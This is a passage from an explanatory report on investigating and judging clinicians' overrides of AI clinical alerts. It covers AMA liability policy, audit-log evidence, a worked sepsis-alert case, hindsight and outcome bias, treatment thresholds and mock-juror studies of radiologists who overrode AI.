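In June 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, adopted a policy of working with regulators and developers on standards for transparency and explainability in decision support. In October it published a voluntary framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the framework would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Applying that test to an override would require much the same evidence as deciding whether the clinician was able to intervene.

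The AMA's liability brief followed at the end of October. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, and argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's legal losses. A hospital could therefore end up paying for a vendor's mistake.

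On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates went further and adopted a policy of seeking laws under which doctors would not be liable for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors if they required the use of a particular product. Bettelheim reports that it is pressing for laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

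Disclosing performance data would help a reviewer most, because it helps show how reliable the displayed confidence was. The protection for doctors who decline AI advice is harder to assess. It could make them more willing to record their real reasons, since writing "I didn't trust it" would be less risky. But a law that protected every refusal would also cover a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without reading it, so its effect would depend heavily on whether legislators limited it to reasonable refusals. The AMA represents the doctors it wants to protect, and patients would need another way to get compensation.

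### Logging as surveillance

A log detailed enough to reconstruct an override can also be used to monitor the clinician. It may show how long she spent reading, how often she disagreed with the software and what reasons she gave. Critics fear that this will discourage justified overrides. If only overrides have to be explained, following bad advice may be safer for a doctor's career than rejecting it.

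Suppose the software is wrong in 5 of every 100 recommendations. A doctor catches four of the five errors and also rejects six correct recommendations, so she overrides ten in total. If she fears having her overrides logged and both numbers halve, she overrides five. Three more patients then get the right treatment, and two more get the wrong one. A manager may see the lower override rate as progress, but it doesn't show how serious the errors are, which determines whether patients are better off overall.

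The evidence that record-keeping discourages overrides is indirect. Clinicians in the emergency-care interviews described earlier worried about archived recommendations, and most nurses in the TechTarget survey had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. Neither source measured whether anyone overrode recommendations less often as a result.

A hospital could restrict access to the logs by letting incident reviewers see identifiable entries, giving managers only department totals, and recording every search. Employment law sometimes requires more. German employers need their works council's agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the AI Act will require employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. These limits wouldn't prevent a court from obtaining the logs.

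People may speak more candidly in a protected review, but other reviewers lose access to what they say. In England, the law generally forbids HSSIB from disclosing what witnesses tell its investigators, though the High Court can order disclosure. A nurse may therefore tell HSSIB that she was exhausted and clicked without reading, and a court that later judges her may never learn this. Hospitals can accept that loss if they keep the ordinary records separately, so that the court can still see what the AI recommended, what the screen displayed and how the nurse responded.

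Retention limits work best if they differ by type of data. The recommendation, an image of the screen, the clinician's response and any stated reason take up little space, so a hospital could keep them for as long as it keeps the patient's chart. It could delete mouse movements, scrolling and other detailed interaction data after perhaps 90 days unless someone had reported harm. Losing the scrolling record would matter less because the hospital would still have the screen image.

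None of these replies removes the extra burden on the clinician who disagrees. The article in Becker's Hospital Review says clinicians should document both reliance on AI and overrides, but it asks for a logged rationale only for overrides. A hospital that asks for explanations of a random sample of overrides could do the same for accepted recommendations, at the same rate. A doctor who accepted a dangerous dose would then be as likely to be asked for an explanation as one who refused it.

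## Assembling the evidence into one account

Even when a hospital has kept all the relevant records, they are stored in separate systems whose clocks may not match, and some important facts exist only in people's memories. An investigator has to combine the records and recollections into one account without overstating its certainty.

In an invented case, a 61-year-old man comes to an emergency department at night with a fever and pain in his side. A nurse draws blood at 02:05. At 02:10 version 4.2 of a sepsis model gives him a score of 0.31, above its alert threshold of 0.25. The alert stays as an icon in the doctor's patient list until 02:19, when somebody using her login opens it for six seconds and dismisses it as "not clinically indicated". At 02:34 a lactate result of 3.9 mmol/L appears in his record. Lactate often rises when tissues are short of oxygen, and a normal result is below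 about 2. At 05:40 the doctor writes a note that includes the words "sepsis alert reviewed". The patient enters intensive care at 09:00. Weeks later, somebody re-runs the case on version 4.3 with complete data and gets a score of 0.62.

A hurried reviewer could report the six seconds correctly but misstate the sepsis score as 0.62 and claim without proof that the doctor spent that time ignoring it.

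### Methods to borrow

Investigators have published very little about AI overrides. HSSIB's investigation of AI scribes will cover accountability as well as harm, but Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS from compliance questions to formal investigation* expects its findings in summer 2027. Many incidents may never reach an investigator. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) quotes HSSIB's concern that the routes for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents are not yet mature.

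Reports to regulators don't fill the gap. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, 16% of which described actual harm. Such reports rarely separate the AI's part from that of the hardware, the data transfer or the user. The paper also describes a review of 1,469 patient encounters at Kenyan clinics, in which reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115. That advice appeared in the final documentation of 67 of those encounters. The clinicians in the other 48 may have rejected the advice or never read it.

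The best available method therefore comes from ordinary incident investigation. *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents* (Vincent, Adams and colleagues, 2024) sets out the latest version of the London Protocol, a widely used guide to investigating harm in healthcare. It treats an incident as evidence about the whole healthcare system and recommends keeping the analysis separate from any disciplinary process. The team needs at least two people, one who knows the clinical setting and one who knows how to investigate, and neither should manage the staff they interview.

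Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026), in *After harm involving AI*, propose adapting the protocol to AI by reconstructing how the clinician, the software and the setting worked together as care unfolded. They argue that investigators need only enough evidence to explain what happened, not every internal computation of the software, just as they don't normally need complete access to a clinician's thoughts. This is a sensible standard, but the article is a short letter and doesn't test it on a case.

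An AI case usually needs a third team member who understands health records. Sittig and Wright (2023), in *Identifying a Clinical Informatics or Electronic Health Record Expert Witness*, explain that printed records often group entries by document type, so even putting events in order can require an expert.

### Securing the data

The investigator should start with whatever will disappear first. Dean Sittig, who also testifies as an expert witness, says in ASHRM's *Mitigating Audit Log-Related Risk in Medical Professional Liability Cases*, a podcast for hospital risk managers, that infusion pumps and blood pressure monitors have small logs of their own. Hospitals don't keep these as long as the main audit log, and lawyers usually start work two or three years after the event. In the sepsis case, a sensible order would be:

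1. The internal logs of the bedside monitor and the machine that measured the lactate, with a photograph of each device's clock beside a reference clock.
2. Short written statements from the doctor and the nurse, before anyone shows them the logs.
3. The stored output of the sepsis model, and a working copy of version 4.2 or the vendor's written promise to keep one.
4. The alert's layout and the list of dismissal reasons in use that night.
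5. The audit log, the chart and the staff rota.

The investigator should export the audit log once and save the exact search that produced it. Sittig has seen hospitals get into trouble by producing several slightly different copies over time. The differences are usually harmless, but they make the hospital look as if it doesn't understand its own records.

The team should record how the alert worked before anyone repairs it. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that reads prostate scans, advises radiology teams to preserve the scans, AI outputs and heat maps after a serious incident and to avoid local fixes during the investigation. A hospital can save a dangerous alert's settings in an afternoon and then switch it off, so it doesn't need to leave the alert running for months to protect evidence. The hospital also has a legal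 reason to preserve these records. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that courts may draw adverse inferences against a party that fails to preserve information within its control.

### Aligning the clocks

The nurse measured the lactate on an emergency department analyser, which printed the result before sending it to the health record. The analyser's log records the printout at 02:16. If that time is right, a printed lactate of 3.9 was available three minutes before the doctor dismissed the alert, which makes her decision look much worse.

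The photograph shows that the analyser's clock is 11 minutes behind the health record's. Define the offset as the device's time minus the reference time, here −11 minutes. Then:

corrected time = device time − offset = 02:16 + 11 minutes = 02:27

The printout therefore appeared eight minutes after the dismissal. The clock may have drifted between that night and the photograph, but the offset would have to be wrong by more than eight minutes to reverse the order. An investigator should check this for every pair of events whose order matters, and can leave the other clocks roughly aligned.

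Without a photograph, the investigator could use messages that both systems logged. The analyser sent this result at 02:23 by its own clock, and the health record received it at 02:34. The 11-minute gap could mean that the analyser's clock was slow or that the message waited in a queue. The investigator can't tell which from one message, but a queue would probably delay some messages more than others. If the analyser sent 40 results that night and every gap was close to 11 minutes, a slow clock is the better explanation.

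Even with accurate clocks, a recorded time can be later than the event. Sittig gives the example of a nurse who measures a blood pressure at noon and enters it at 12:05. In the sepsis case, the nurse scanned the sample's label as she drew the blood, so 02:05 is reliable. If she had typed the time at the end of her shift, it would be an estimate.

### Building the timeline and grading each fact

Vincent and colleagues suggest several formats for a chronology, including a flow chart and a grid of times and people. Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England patient safety incident investigation tools* includes a worksheet for compiling one. A grid with a column for each person is useful here because it shows that the doctor's login has no entries between 02:05 and 02:13. She could have been at the bedside, on the phone or having a coffee during that time.

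Each fact also needs a label for how the investigator knows it. A fact is "recorded" if a person or system logged it at the time, "testified" if somebody reported it afterwards, and "inferred" if it follows from other facts together with an assumption, which the investigator should write down. Anything else is "unknown" and belongs in the timeline too, because readers tend to fill gaps with guesses.

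| Corrected time | Fact | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 02:05 | Nurse draws blood | Recorded |
| 02:08 | Monitor takes an unscheduled blood pressure reading | Recorded |
| About 02:08 | Doctor examines the patient | Testified by the doctor and the nurse |
| 02:10 | Model 4.2 gives 0.31 against a threshold of 0.25 | Recorded |
| 02:19 | Doctor's login opens the alert for six seconds and dismisses it | Recorded |
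| 02:19 | The doctor herself is using that login | Inferred; assumes nobody borrowed her session |
| 02:19 | Wording, colours and numbers in the alert window | Unknown |
| 02:24 | Doctor orders a kidney scan | Recorded |
| 02:27 | Analyser prints the lactate of 3.9 | Recorded; time inferred from the clock correction |
| 02:34 | Lactate reaches the health record | Recorded |
| ? | Doctor learns of the lactate | Unknown |
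| 05:40 | Doctor writes "sepsis alert reviewed" | Recorded |
| 09:00 | Patient enters intensive care | Recorded |

The 05:40 note should be labeled "recorded" for the fact that the doctor wrote it at that time, and "testimony" for its account of 02:19, which she gave more than three hours later and after the lactate result had arrived. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* reports that courts treat the chart as the most compelling evidence in a dispute, but the automatic log is better evidence than this note of what happened at 02:19. The investigator should also check the note's edit history and find out whether the phrase "sepsis alert reviewed" came from a template or an AI scribe.

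A label doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Eoghan Casey, a specialist in digital forensics, devised a Certainty Scale to rate that strength, and *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment* uses it in a procedure for grading digital evidence. According to Knowt's *Digital Evidence and the Law*, a set of student notes, the scale runs from C0 to C6. A single source that somebody could have altered is C2, and several independent, protected sources that agree are C5. Independence is easy to overestimate. The sepsis tool's log and the audit log both record the dismissal, but they count as only one source if one system copied the entry from the other.

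Sittig and Wright list twelve questions that lawyers commonly put to health-record experts, and they make a good check on a timeline:

- Which clinicians took part in the patient's care? Whose records did a user open, what did the user do there, and where was the clinician at the time?
- Who made an entry, when did they make it, and did anyone change it later?
- How long did the clinician spend on a screen, and when was a result available or reviewed?
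- How should the software work? Did a transmission reach its destination in the right format? Did an error in the design, development or use of the software lead to the harm?

In the sepsis case, the investigator can answer most of these questions from the records. They don't show when the doctor reviewed the lactate, because her summary page displays new results without a click. They also don't show exactly where she was before 02:13. For an AI case, the investigator should also ask which version of the AI produced the output, which inputs it used, and how the output looked on the screen.

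None of the twelve questions covers why the clinician acted, because the logs can't show that. Sittig says in the podcast that an audit log can show what somebody did and when, but not what they were thinking, which is often the issue in a malpractice case. He compares the log to holiday snapshots rather than a film, because somebody still has to work out what happened between the snapshots.

He also describes a radiologist whose log showed he spent eight seconds on a CT scan with hundreds of images, which looked bad for him because that is too short to study them. The clinician's six seconds on the alert were enough to read a one-line warning. If the alert also had a paragraph of explanation and a chart of the patient's vital signs, she can't have read all of it. The investigator needs to know what the alert looked like before drawing any conclusion from the six seconds.

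### What the re-run distorts

The re-run changed the model's version and the patient's data together, so the 0.62 doesn't show how much each contributed. The vendor still has version 4.2, and the investigator can restore the as-known state of the data at 02:10. That allows four runs:

| | Data held at 02:10 | Complete data |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Version 4.3 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

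The first run reproduces the original score, which suggests that the investigator has restored the right version and data. The later data alone add 0.21 and the new version alone adds 0.05. The remaining 0.05 of the rise appears only when both change, presumably because version 4.3 gives more weight to some of the later data. Most of the apparent strength of the warning therefore came from information that nobody had at 02:10.

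The re-run misrepresents several facts about the decision:

- The score was 0.31, not 0.62.
- It was 0.06 above the threshold, not 0.37. Version 4.3 may also use a different threshold.
- The lactate was not in the data. It reached the record 24 minutes after the model produced the score and 15 minutes after the dismissal.
- If the alert changes colour or wording as the score rises, the doctor may have seen a milder warning than the re-run would display.

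The complete data used in the re-run may even include the treatment. If the hospital gave antibiotics for sepsis at 08:00 and that order was one of the model's inputs, the model was partly predicting sepsis from a diagnosis doctors had already made. The re-run does not change the other facts, including when the doctor dismissed the recommendation and which reason the doctor selected.

Investigators will probably meet this problem often. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices on the US market had received software updates.

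The 0.52 is a reason to check whether version 4.2 scored the patient again once the lactate arrived. If it did, it should have issued a second alert. Some tools might silence repeat alerts for several hours after a dismissal. If this one did, the click at 02:19 would have hidden a stronger warning at 02:34, and the investigator would need to find out whether anyone had told the doctor that dismissing an alert could do this.

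### Testing three accounts

After establishing the timeline, the investigator writes down every plausible explanation for the dismissal before favouring one. Casey (2025) teaches in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* that investigators observe only the results of an event and should weigh them against competing hypotheses. Three accounts fit the basic facts.

- Considered rejection: the doctor read the alert, compared it with the charted data and decided that sepsis was unlikely.
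- Reflex dismissal: she closed the alert without weighing it.
- Uncharted findings: she rejected it because of what she had found at the bedside, and never wrote the findings down.

The doctor gives the third account in her interview three weeks later. She says the patient was warm, alert and tender over one kidney, so she suspected a kidney stone. By then she knew he had gone to intensive care, so the investigator looks for evidence that would differ depending on which account is true.

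| Evidence | Considered rejection | Reflex dismissal | Uncharted findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert open for six seconds | Possible if the alert was short | Expected | Possible if she had already decided |
| Her login was in another patient's chart from 02:13 and first opened this one at 02:18 | Leaves a minute to read the data | Fits | Fits |
| She gave the same reason for all nine alerts she dismissed that night | Slightly against | Fits | Slightly against |
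| Nurse says the doctor examined the patient and asked for an extra blood pressure reading | Neutral | Slightly against | Fits |
| Kidney scan ordered at 02:24 | Fits | Slightly against | Fits well |
| "Sepsis alert reviewed" at 05:40 | Fits | Fits | Fits, but mentions no findings |

The six seconds look damning but prove little, and the investigator can estimate how little. *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment* recommends Bayesian reasoning, in which a piece of evidence changes the odds between two accounts according to how much more likely it is under one than the other:

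new odds = old odds × P(evidence | reflex) / P(evidence | findings)

Suppose the doctor's earlier alerts include 30 that she opened soon after documenting an examination of the patient, and she closed 18 of those (60%) within six seconds. Another 30 interrupted her while she was working on a different patient, and she closed 27 of those (90%) that quickly. If the first group represents considered dismissals and the second represents reflex dismissals, a reflex dismissal is 1.5 times as likely to be that quick (0.9 / 0.6). An investigator who began with even odds would therefore put the chance of a reflex dismissal at 60% after seeing an alert closed within six seconds, which is too weak to support a finding. The second group is also only a rough sample of reflex dismissals, since she may have considered some of the alerts that interrupted her.

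The nine identical reasons are also weak evidence, because "Not clinically indicated" is the first option on the list and all nine alerts may have been false alarms. The investigator could check whether the clinician's colleagues also choose the first option most of the time.

The blood pressure reading is better evidence, but only in combination with the nurse's statement. The monitor's log shows that somebody took a reading at 02:08, but a nurse who had just drawn blood might well take one without being asked. The nurse says the doctor asked for it. She said so before she had discussed the case with the doctor or seen the log, so her statement and the log support each other.

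The scan order is the strongest evidence for the doctor's account. She placed it five minutes after dismissing the alert, before the lactate or the outcome could have influenced her. It shows that she was thinking about the patient's kidneys around the time of the dismissal, but not that she weighed the alert against that suspicion. A doctor who already had a diagnosis in mind could have examined the patient carefully and still closed the alert by reflex.

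The investigator could therefore write:

*The doctor probably examined the patient at about 02:08 and suspected a kidney stone by 02:24. The evidence doesn't establish whether she read the alert or whether her findings were the reason she dismissed it.*

This shows that she assessed the patient before dismissing the alert, unless both she and the nurse are mistaken, but it doesn't settle which of the three accounts is right. A suspected stone may not have been a good enough reason to dismiss the alert, since an infected stone can itself cause sepsis.

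### Looking beyond the doctor

An investigation that stopped here would cover only one doctor. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns of "root cause seduction", the temptation to settle for a single cause, and notes that many hospital analyses stop at a human error without examining its causes. Investigators using the London Protocol instead consider factors that may have contributed at eight levels. *From Blame to Learning* lists these levels, which include the patient, the team, the work environment, and information systems and technology.

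In the sepsis case, this would lead the investigator to ask why the alert sat unopened for nine minutes, how many patients the doctor had, and who was supposed to tell her about an abnormal lactate. Vincent and colleagues also recommend watching people work in the department and asking staff to re-enact a task. Here, other doctors could respond to the same alert on a simulated patient, which would show whether six seconds is unusual. The investigator should describe each problem specifically enough that it can be checked and fixed, writing "nobody recorded telling the doctor about the lactate" rather than "poor sepsis care".

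Many hospitals lack the skill to do this. HSSIB reported in October 2025 that NHS investigators had difficulty applying such tools, and it suggested publishing example investigations for them to learn from.

### A minimum record

Most of what remained unknown in the sepsis case would have been easy to record at the time. Nobody saved how the alert looked, so the investigator can't tell how much of it the doctor could have read in six seconds. She had no quick way to enter "tender over kidney, ?stone", so her reason is known only from memory. The hospital didn't record her workload. The table lists the smallest set of fields that would have filled these gaps and prevented the errors with the clocks and the re-run.

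| Field | Element it serves | When captured | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, threshold and score | AI's output | When the model runs | AI tool |
| Inputs, with the times they were true and received | AI's output | When the model runs | AI tool |
| Image of the alert | Display; displayed confidence | When it appears | Health record system |
| Local accuracy figures given to staff | Displayed confidence | At training and after each update | Hospital's AI lead |
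| Times of display, opening and closing, with user and workstation | Display | Automatically | Health record system |
| Patients and unopened alerts assigned to the clinician | Ability to intervene | At the response | Health record system |
| Who may override, and whether the response took effect | Ability to intervene | Policy in advance; effect at the response | Hospital; AI tool |
| Response and main reason, in a few words | Factors behind the choice | At the response | Clinician |
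| Orders in the following hour | Factors behind the choice | Automatically | Health record system |
| Offset of each device's clock | Order of events in every element | Daily | IT department |

The clinician fills in only one of the ten fields, and a hospital could require typed text only for the most serious alerts, such as sepsis alerts.

The hospital also needs to check that the record works. It shouldn't assume that a national body has done so. According to Bird & Bird's summary, HSSIB's May 2026 report on electronic prescribing found inadequate national oversight of compliance with digital safety standards. Sittig advises risk managers to test the audit log by watching a doctor at work, much as the researchers who traced the 799 alerts did with simulated patients. The same exercise would work for an override. A doctor would dismiss an alert on a simulated patient and seal her reason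 in an envelope, and a colleague who wasn't in the room would try to reconstruct the decision from the record alone.

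## Judging the override

The account of the sepsis case describes what probably happened that night, but it does not establish whether the doctor did anything wrong. A reviewer who goes straight from the records to calling the decision good or bad is likely to treat three separate judgments as one.

- The override was *correct* if, given everything now known about the patient, the clinician's choice was better for him than the software's advice.
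- It was *justified* if a competent clinician could have made the same choice with the information, time and options available at that moment.
- It *caused the harm* if the patient would probably have escaped the harm had the clinician followed the advice.

The verdicts often differ, as some invented cases show.

| Case | Correct? | Justified? | Caused harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor spaces out an antibiotic because the patient passed little urine, and the laboratory later corrects the creatinine | Yes | Yes | No harm occurred |
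| A nurse rejects a faster infusion after finding a slipped sensor, but the pump never receives the rejection | Yes | Yes | No, the software's rate did |
| A doctor withholds a blood thinner from a man who has fallen twice, and he has a stroke | No | Arguable | Probably, if the drug prevents two in three such strokes |
| A doctor dismisses every alert unread, and today's is a false alarm | Yes | No | No harm occurred |

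Developers mostly want to know whether overrides were correct, because that shows where the model goes wrong. Peer reviewers ask whether the override was justified. A negligence claim against the clinician generally fails unless the override was both unjustified and a cause of the harm. The doctor in the last row may be the most dangerous of the four, but nobody is likely to investigate her.

### Judging by what the clinician knew

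The argument for keeping the outcome out of the verdict on justification has six steps:

1. A reviewer who calls an override unjustified is criticising the clinician's choice.
2. A clinician can base a choice only on what she knows or could have found out in the time she had.
3. How the patient later fared was not among those things.
4. The outcome therefore can't count for or against the choice.
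5. People who know an outcome tend to let it count anyway, even when they try not to.
6. Reviewers should therefore judge the choice before they learn the outcome.

Because step 2 includes the words "could have found out", the argument doesn't excuse carelessness. An internist who relies on a month-old potassium result when this morning's is on the same screen can't plead ignorance of the new one.

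Step 5 is based on experiments. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students in Israel read 150 words about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Some students were told that one of the four had happened, and others were told no ending. One group that was told no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, while students who were told that the British had won put the chance at 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an ending as more probable when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more foreseeable than it was.

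Asking people to ignore the ending barely helped. Students told to answer as if they didn't know it still gave it 9.2 points more than students who didn't know. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, and those who believed the Gurkas had won gave it less. Similarly, a reviewer who knows a patient had sepsis will probably notice the fever first.

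FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the experiment, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. People may also be able to correct for hindsight bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 58.85%, then lowered this to 49.22% when the researchers asked them to judge it as if they did not know the outcome. They may have lowered it partly because they took the second question as a sign that they should change their answer.

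Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it ends badly. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, in five studies of how undergraduates judged other people's medical decisions and gambles. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, but they still rated the thinking as better, and the person as more competent, when things turned out well. Students who were asked said outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings.

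Doctors are also influenced by the outcome when they review colleagues' care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists to rate the care. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The severity of the injury made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs. The reviewers used their own sense of reasonable practice rather than written criteria, which probably left more room for the outcome to influence them. But many peer reviews and expert opinions are made the same way.

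### What the outcome can tell a reviewer

Step 4 goes too far if it means reviewers should never learn anything from outcomes. Careless decisions presumably harm patients more often than careful ones, so harm is some evidence of carelessness.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 overrides are careless, and harm follows 20% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. Then 20 careless and 45 careful overrides end in harm. Learning that a patient came to harm therefore raises the chance that the override was careless from 10% to 31% (20 of 65). That is a good reason to open a review, but it doesn't show that the override was careless, because more than two-thirds of the overrides that ended in harm were careful. A hospital that reviews only overrides followed by harm will also miss the other 80 careless ones.

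Once the reviewer has the facts of the decision, the outcome adds little to the judgment, though it can help identify facts missing from the record. A patient who collapsed ten minutes after an override may already have looked ill when the clinician made the decision. The reviewer should look for evidence of how he looked, such as an unscheduled blood pressure reading, and judge the clinician on that evidence.

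Outcomes are most useful when many similar cases can be compared. Fischhoff concedes that someone who had seen several near-identical wars could properly revise the odds after learning how another one ended. Hospitals are often in that position because the same tool produces the same kind of alert every day. If one doctor's overrides end in harm twice as often as those of colleagues with similar patients, the difference is evidence about her judgment that no single case could provide.

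### The treatment threshold

Even a reviewer who knows exactly what the clinician knew has to decide what she should have done with it. For a choice between treating and not treating, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a useful formula in 1975. Call the harm of treating someone who doesn't need it *H*, the benefit of treating someone who does *B*, and the probability of illness *p*. Treating is better on average if

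*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

which is true whenever *p* is above the treatment threshold:

threshold = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The invented sepsis tool's alerts are right 15.5% of the time. If antibiotics help a septic patient nine times as much as they harm a patient without sepsis, the threshold for treating is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Because 15.5% is above that threshold, the doctor should follow the advice. Treating 1,000 patients with alerts would bring 155 × 9 = 1,395 units of benefit and 845 units of harm.

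Now suppose the doctor finds something at the bedside that is half as common in septic patients as in the others. That halves the odds:

0.155 / 0.845 = 0.183

0.183 / 2 = 0.092

0.092 / 1.092 = 8.4%

The risk is now below 10%, so the override is justified. About one in twelve of these patients still has sepsis. If doctors made 100 equally justified overrides, about eight septic patients would go without antibiotics, and those eight are the cases most likely to reach a review panel.

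The reviewer can't halve the odds again for a finding that the software had already used, such as a normal temperature. The reviewer should also start from the patient's own risk if it was stored. For the patient whose score meant a 24% risk, halving the odds would lower the risk only to 13.6%, so the doctor should still treat.

The ratio of benefit to harm is the most debatable input. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 20% and the doctor needs no bedside finding to justify the override. If the benefit is 19 times the harm, the threshold drops to 5% and the bedside finding isn't enough to justify it. Competent doctors could disagree within that range. A reviewer should therefore call an override unjustified only if no reasonable ratio supports it, and should write down the range of reasonable ratios before reading the case.

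The formula also leaves out the option of a quick test. A doctor who orders one and returns in half an hour has postponed the decision about whether to treat, and the reviewer has to weigh how the delay could harm the patient.

### How chart reviewers rate overrides

Hospitals and researchers usually judge overrides by having experts read the charts. Most of the evidence concerns rule-based drug alerts, and the results vary with the criteria. In the study of 36 primary care practices described earlier, the panel approved 338 of 496 overrides (68%). Among the intensive care overrides labelled "Inaccurate warning", reviewers agreed with the clinician on 61 of 78 dose or allergy alerts (78%) but on none of the 15 drug interaction alerts. The reviewers counted an interaction alert as accurate if the combination could ever harm the patient. A panel that asked whether the override was reasonable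 for a closely monitored patient might have approved several of the 15.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians are careless, even when it is above 90%, as in some of the older drug-alert studies. A doctor who knew every patient's true diagnosis would override 84.5% of the sepsis tool's alerts, because that many are false.

Reviewers also disagree with one another. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists assessed 48 reports and agreed about the appropriateness of care more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001). A p-value that small shows that the agreement was real, not that it was strong. The usual measure of strength is kappa:

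kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each call 90% of overrides appropriate, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Actual agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A panel's 85% agreement may therefore mostly reflect its reviewers' shared tendency to approve overrides.

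Strong agreement among reviewers wouldn't prove that they were right. If they all know that the patient died, they may agree because they share the same bias.

### How mock jurors judge overrides

Jurors know the outcome before they hear about the decision. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who argues that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. The defence is harder still if an AI system marked the abnormality at the time.

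Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues measured this effect in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study. They had 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and another 682 read about one who missed a cancer. They varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

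| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist's defence clearly suffered when the AI had correctly flagged the abnormality, but was neither helped nor harmed when the AI had also missed it. Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the defence in the brain bleed case and less clearly in the cancer case. Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, is that people tend to imagine AI as nearly perfect and become more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it once they learn it isn't.

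At least part of the gap between 56.3% and 72.9% is justified, because a radiologist whose screen shows a flag has a reason to look harder that a radiologist without AI doesn't have. Missing the same bleed is therefore a worse lapse. A 50% false discovery rate means that half of the flags are wrong and half are right. That is a very high risk to dismiss before a patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes a brain bleed worse. The radiologist's own reading lowers the risk by an amount that depends on how often radiologists miss bleeds. If she didn't know the error rate when she read the scan, it can't have been her reason for overriding the flag.

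The group's next experiment, reported in the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the order of work matters. In it, 282 people read about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without AI and then again with it. In the single-read version, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-read version (p = 0.0002).

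News coverage of this result needs checking. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) states near the top that participants sided with the patient more often after a double read. This is backwards, although the article gives the right figures further down. Carey writes in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that jurors penalised doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI, but the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding in both versions. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the study did not explore why the participants judged as they did.

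A likely reason is that the first reading shows that the radiologist formed her own opinion. To benefit from this, she needs a time-stamped entry proving that she read the scan before the AI result appeared. Virtual Radiologic, an American radiology company, routinely creates such a record. According to Carey, it runs its AI only after the radiologist has signed the report. If the two differ, a second radiologist arbitrates and can send the case back to the original reader, who decides whether to change the report. Each override then leaves a record of the initial opinion, the contrary AI result and the final decision, in that order. The experiment doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who had also refused to change her mind after a colleague disagreed.

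All these participants read a short description, with no cross-examination or deliberation. They all knew that the patient had suffered serious harm, so the experiments can't show how much the outcome affected their judgments.

### The standard of care

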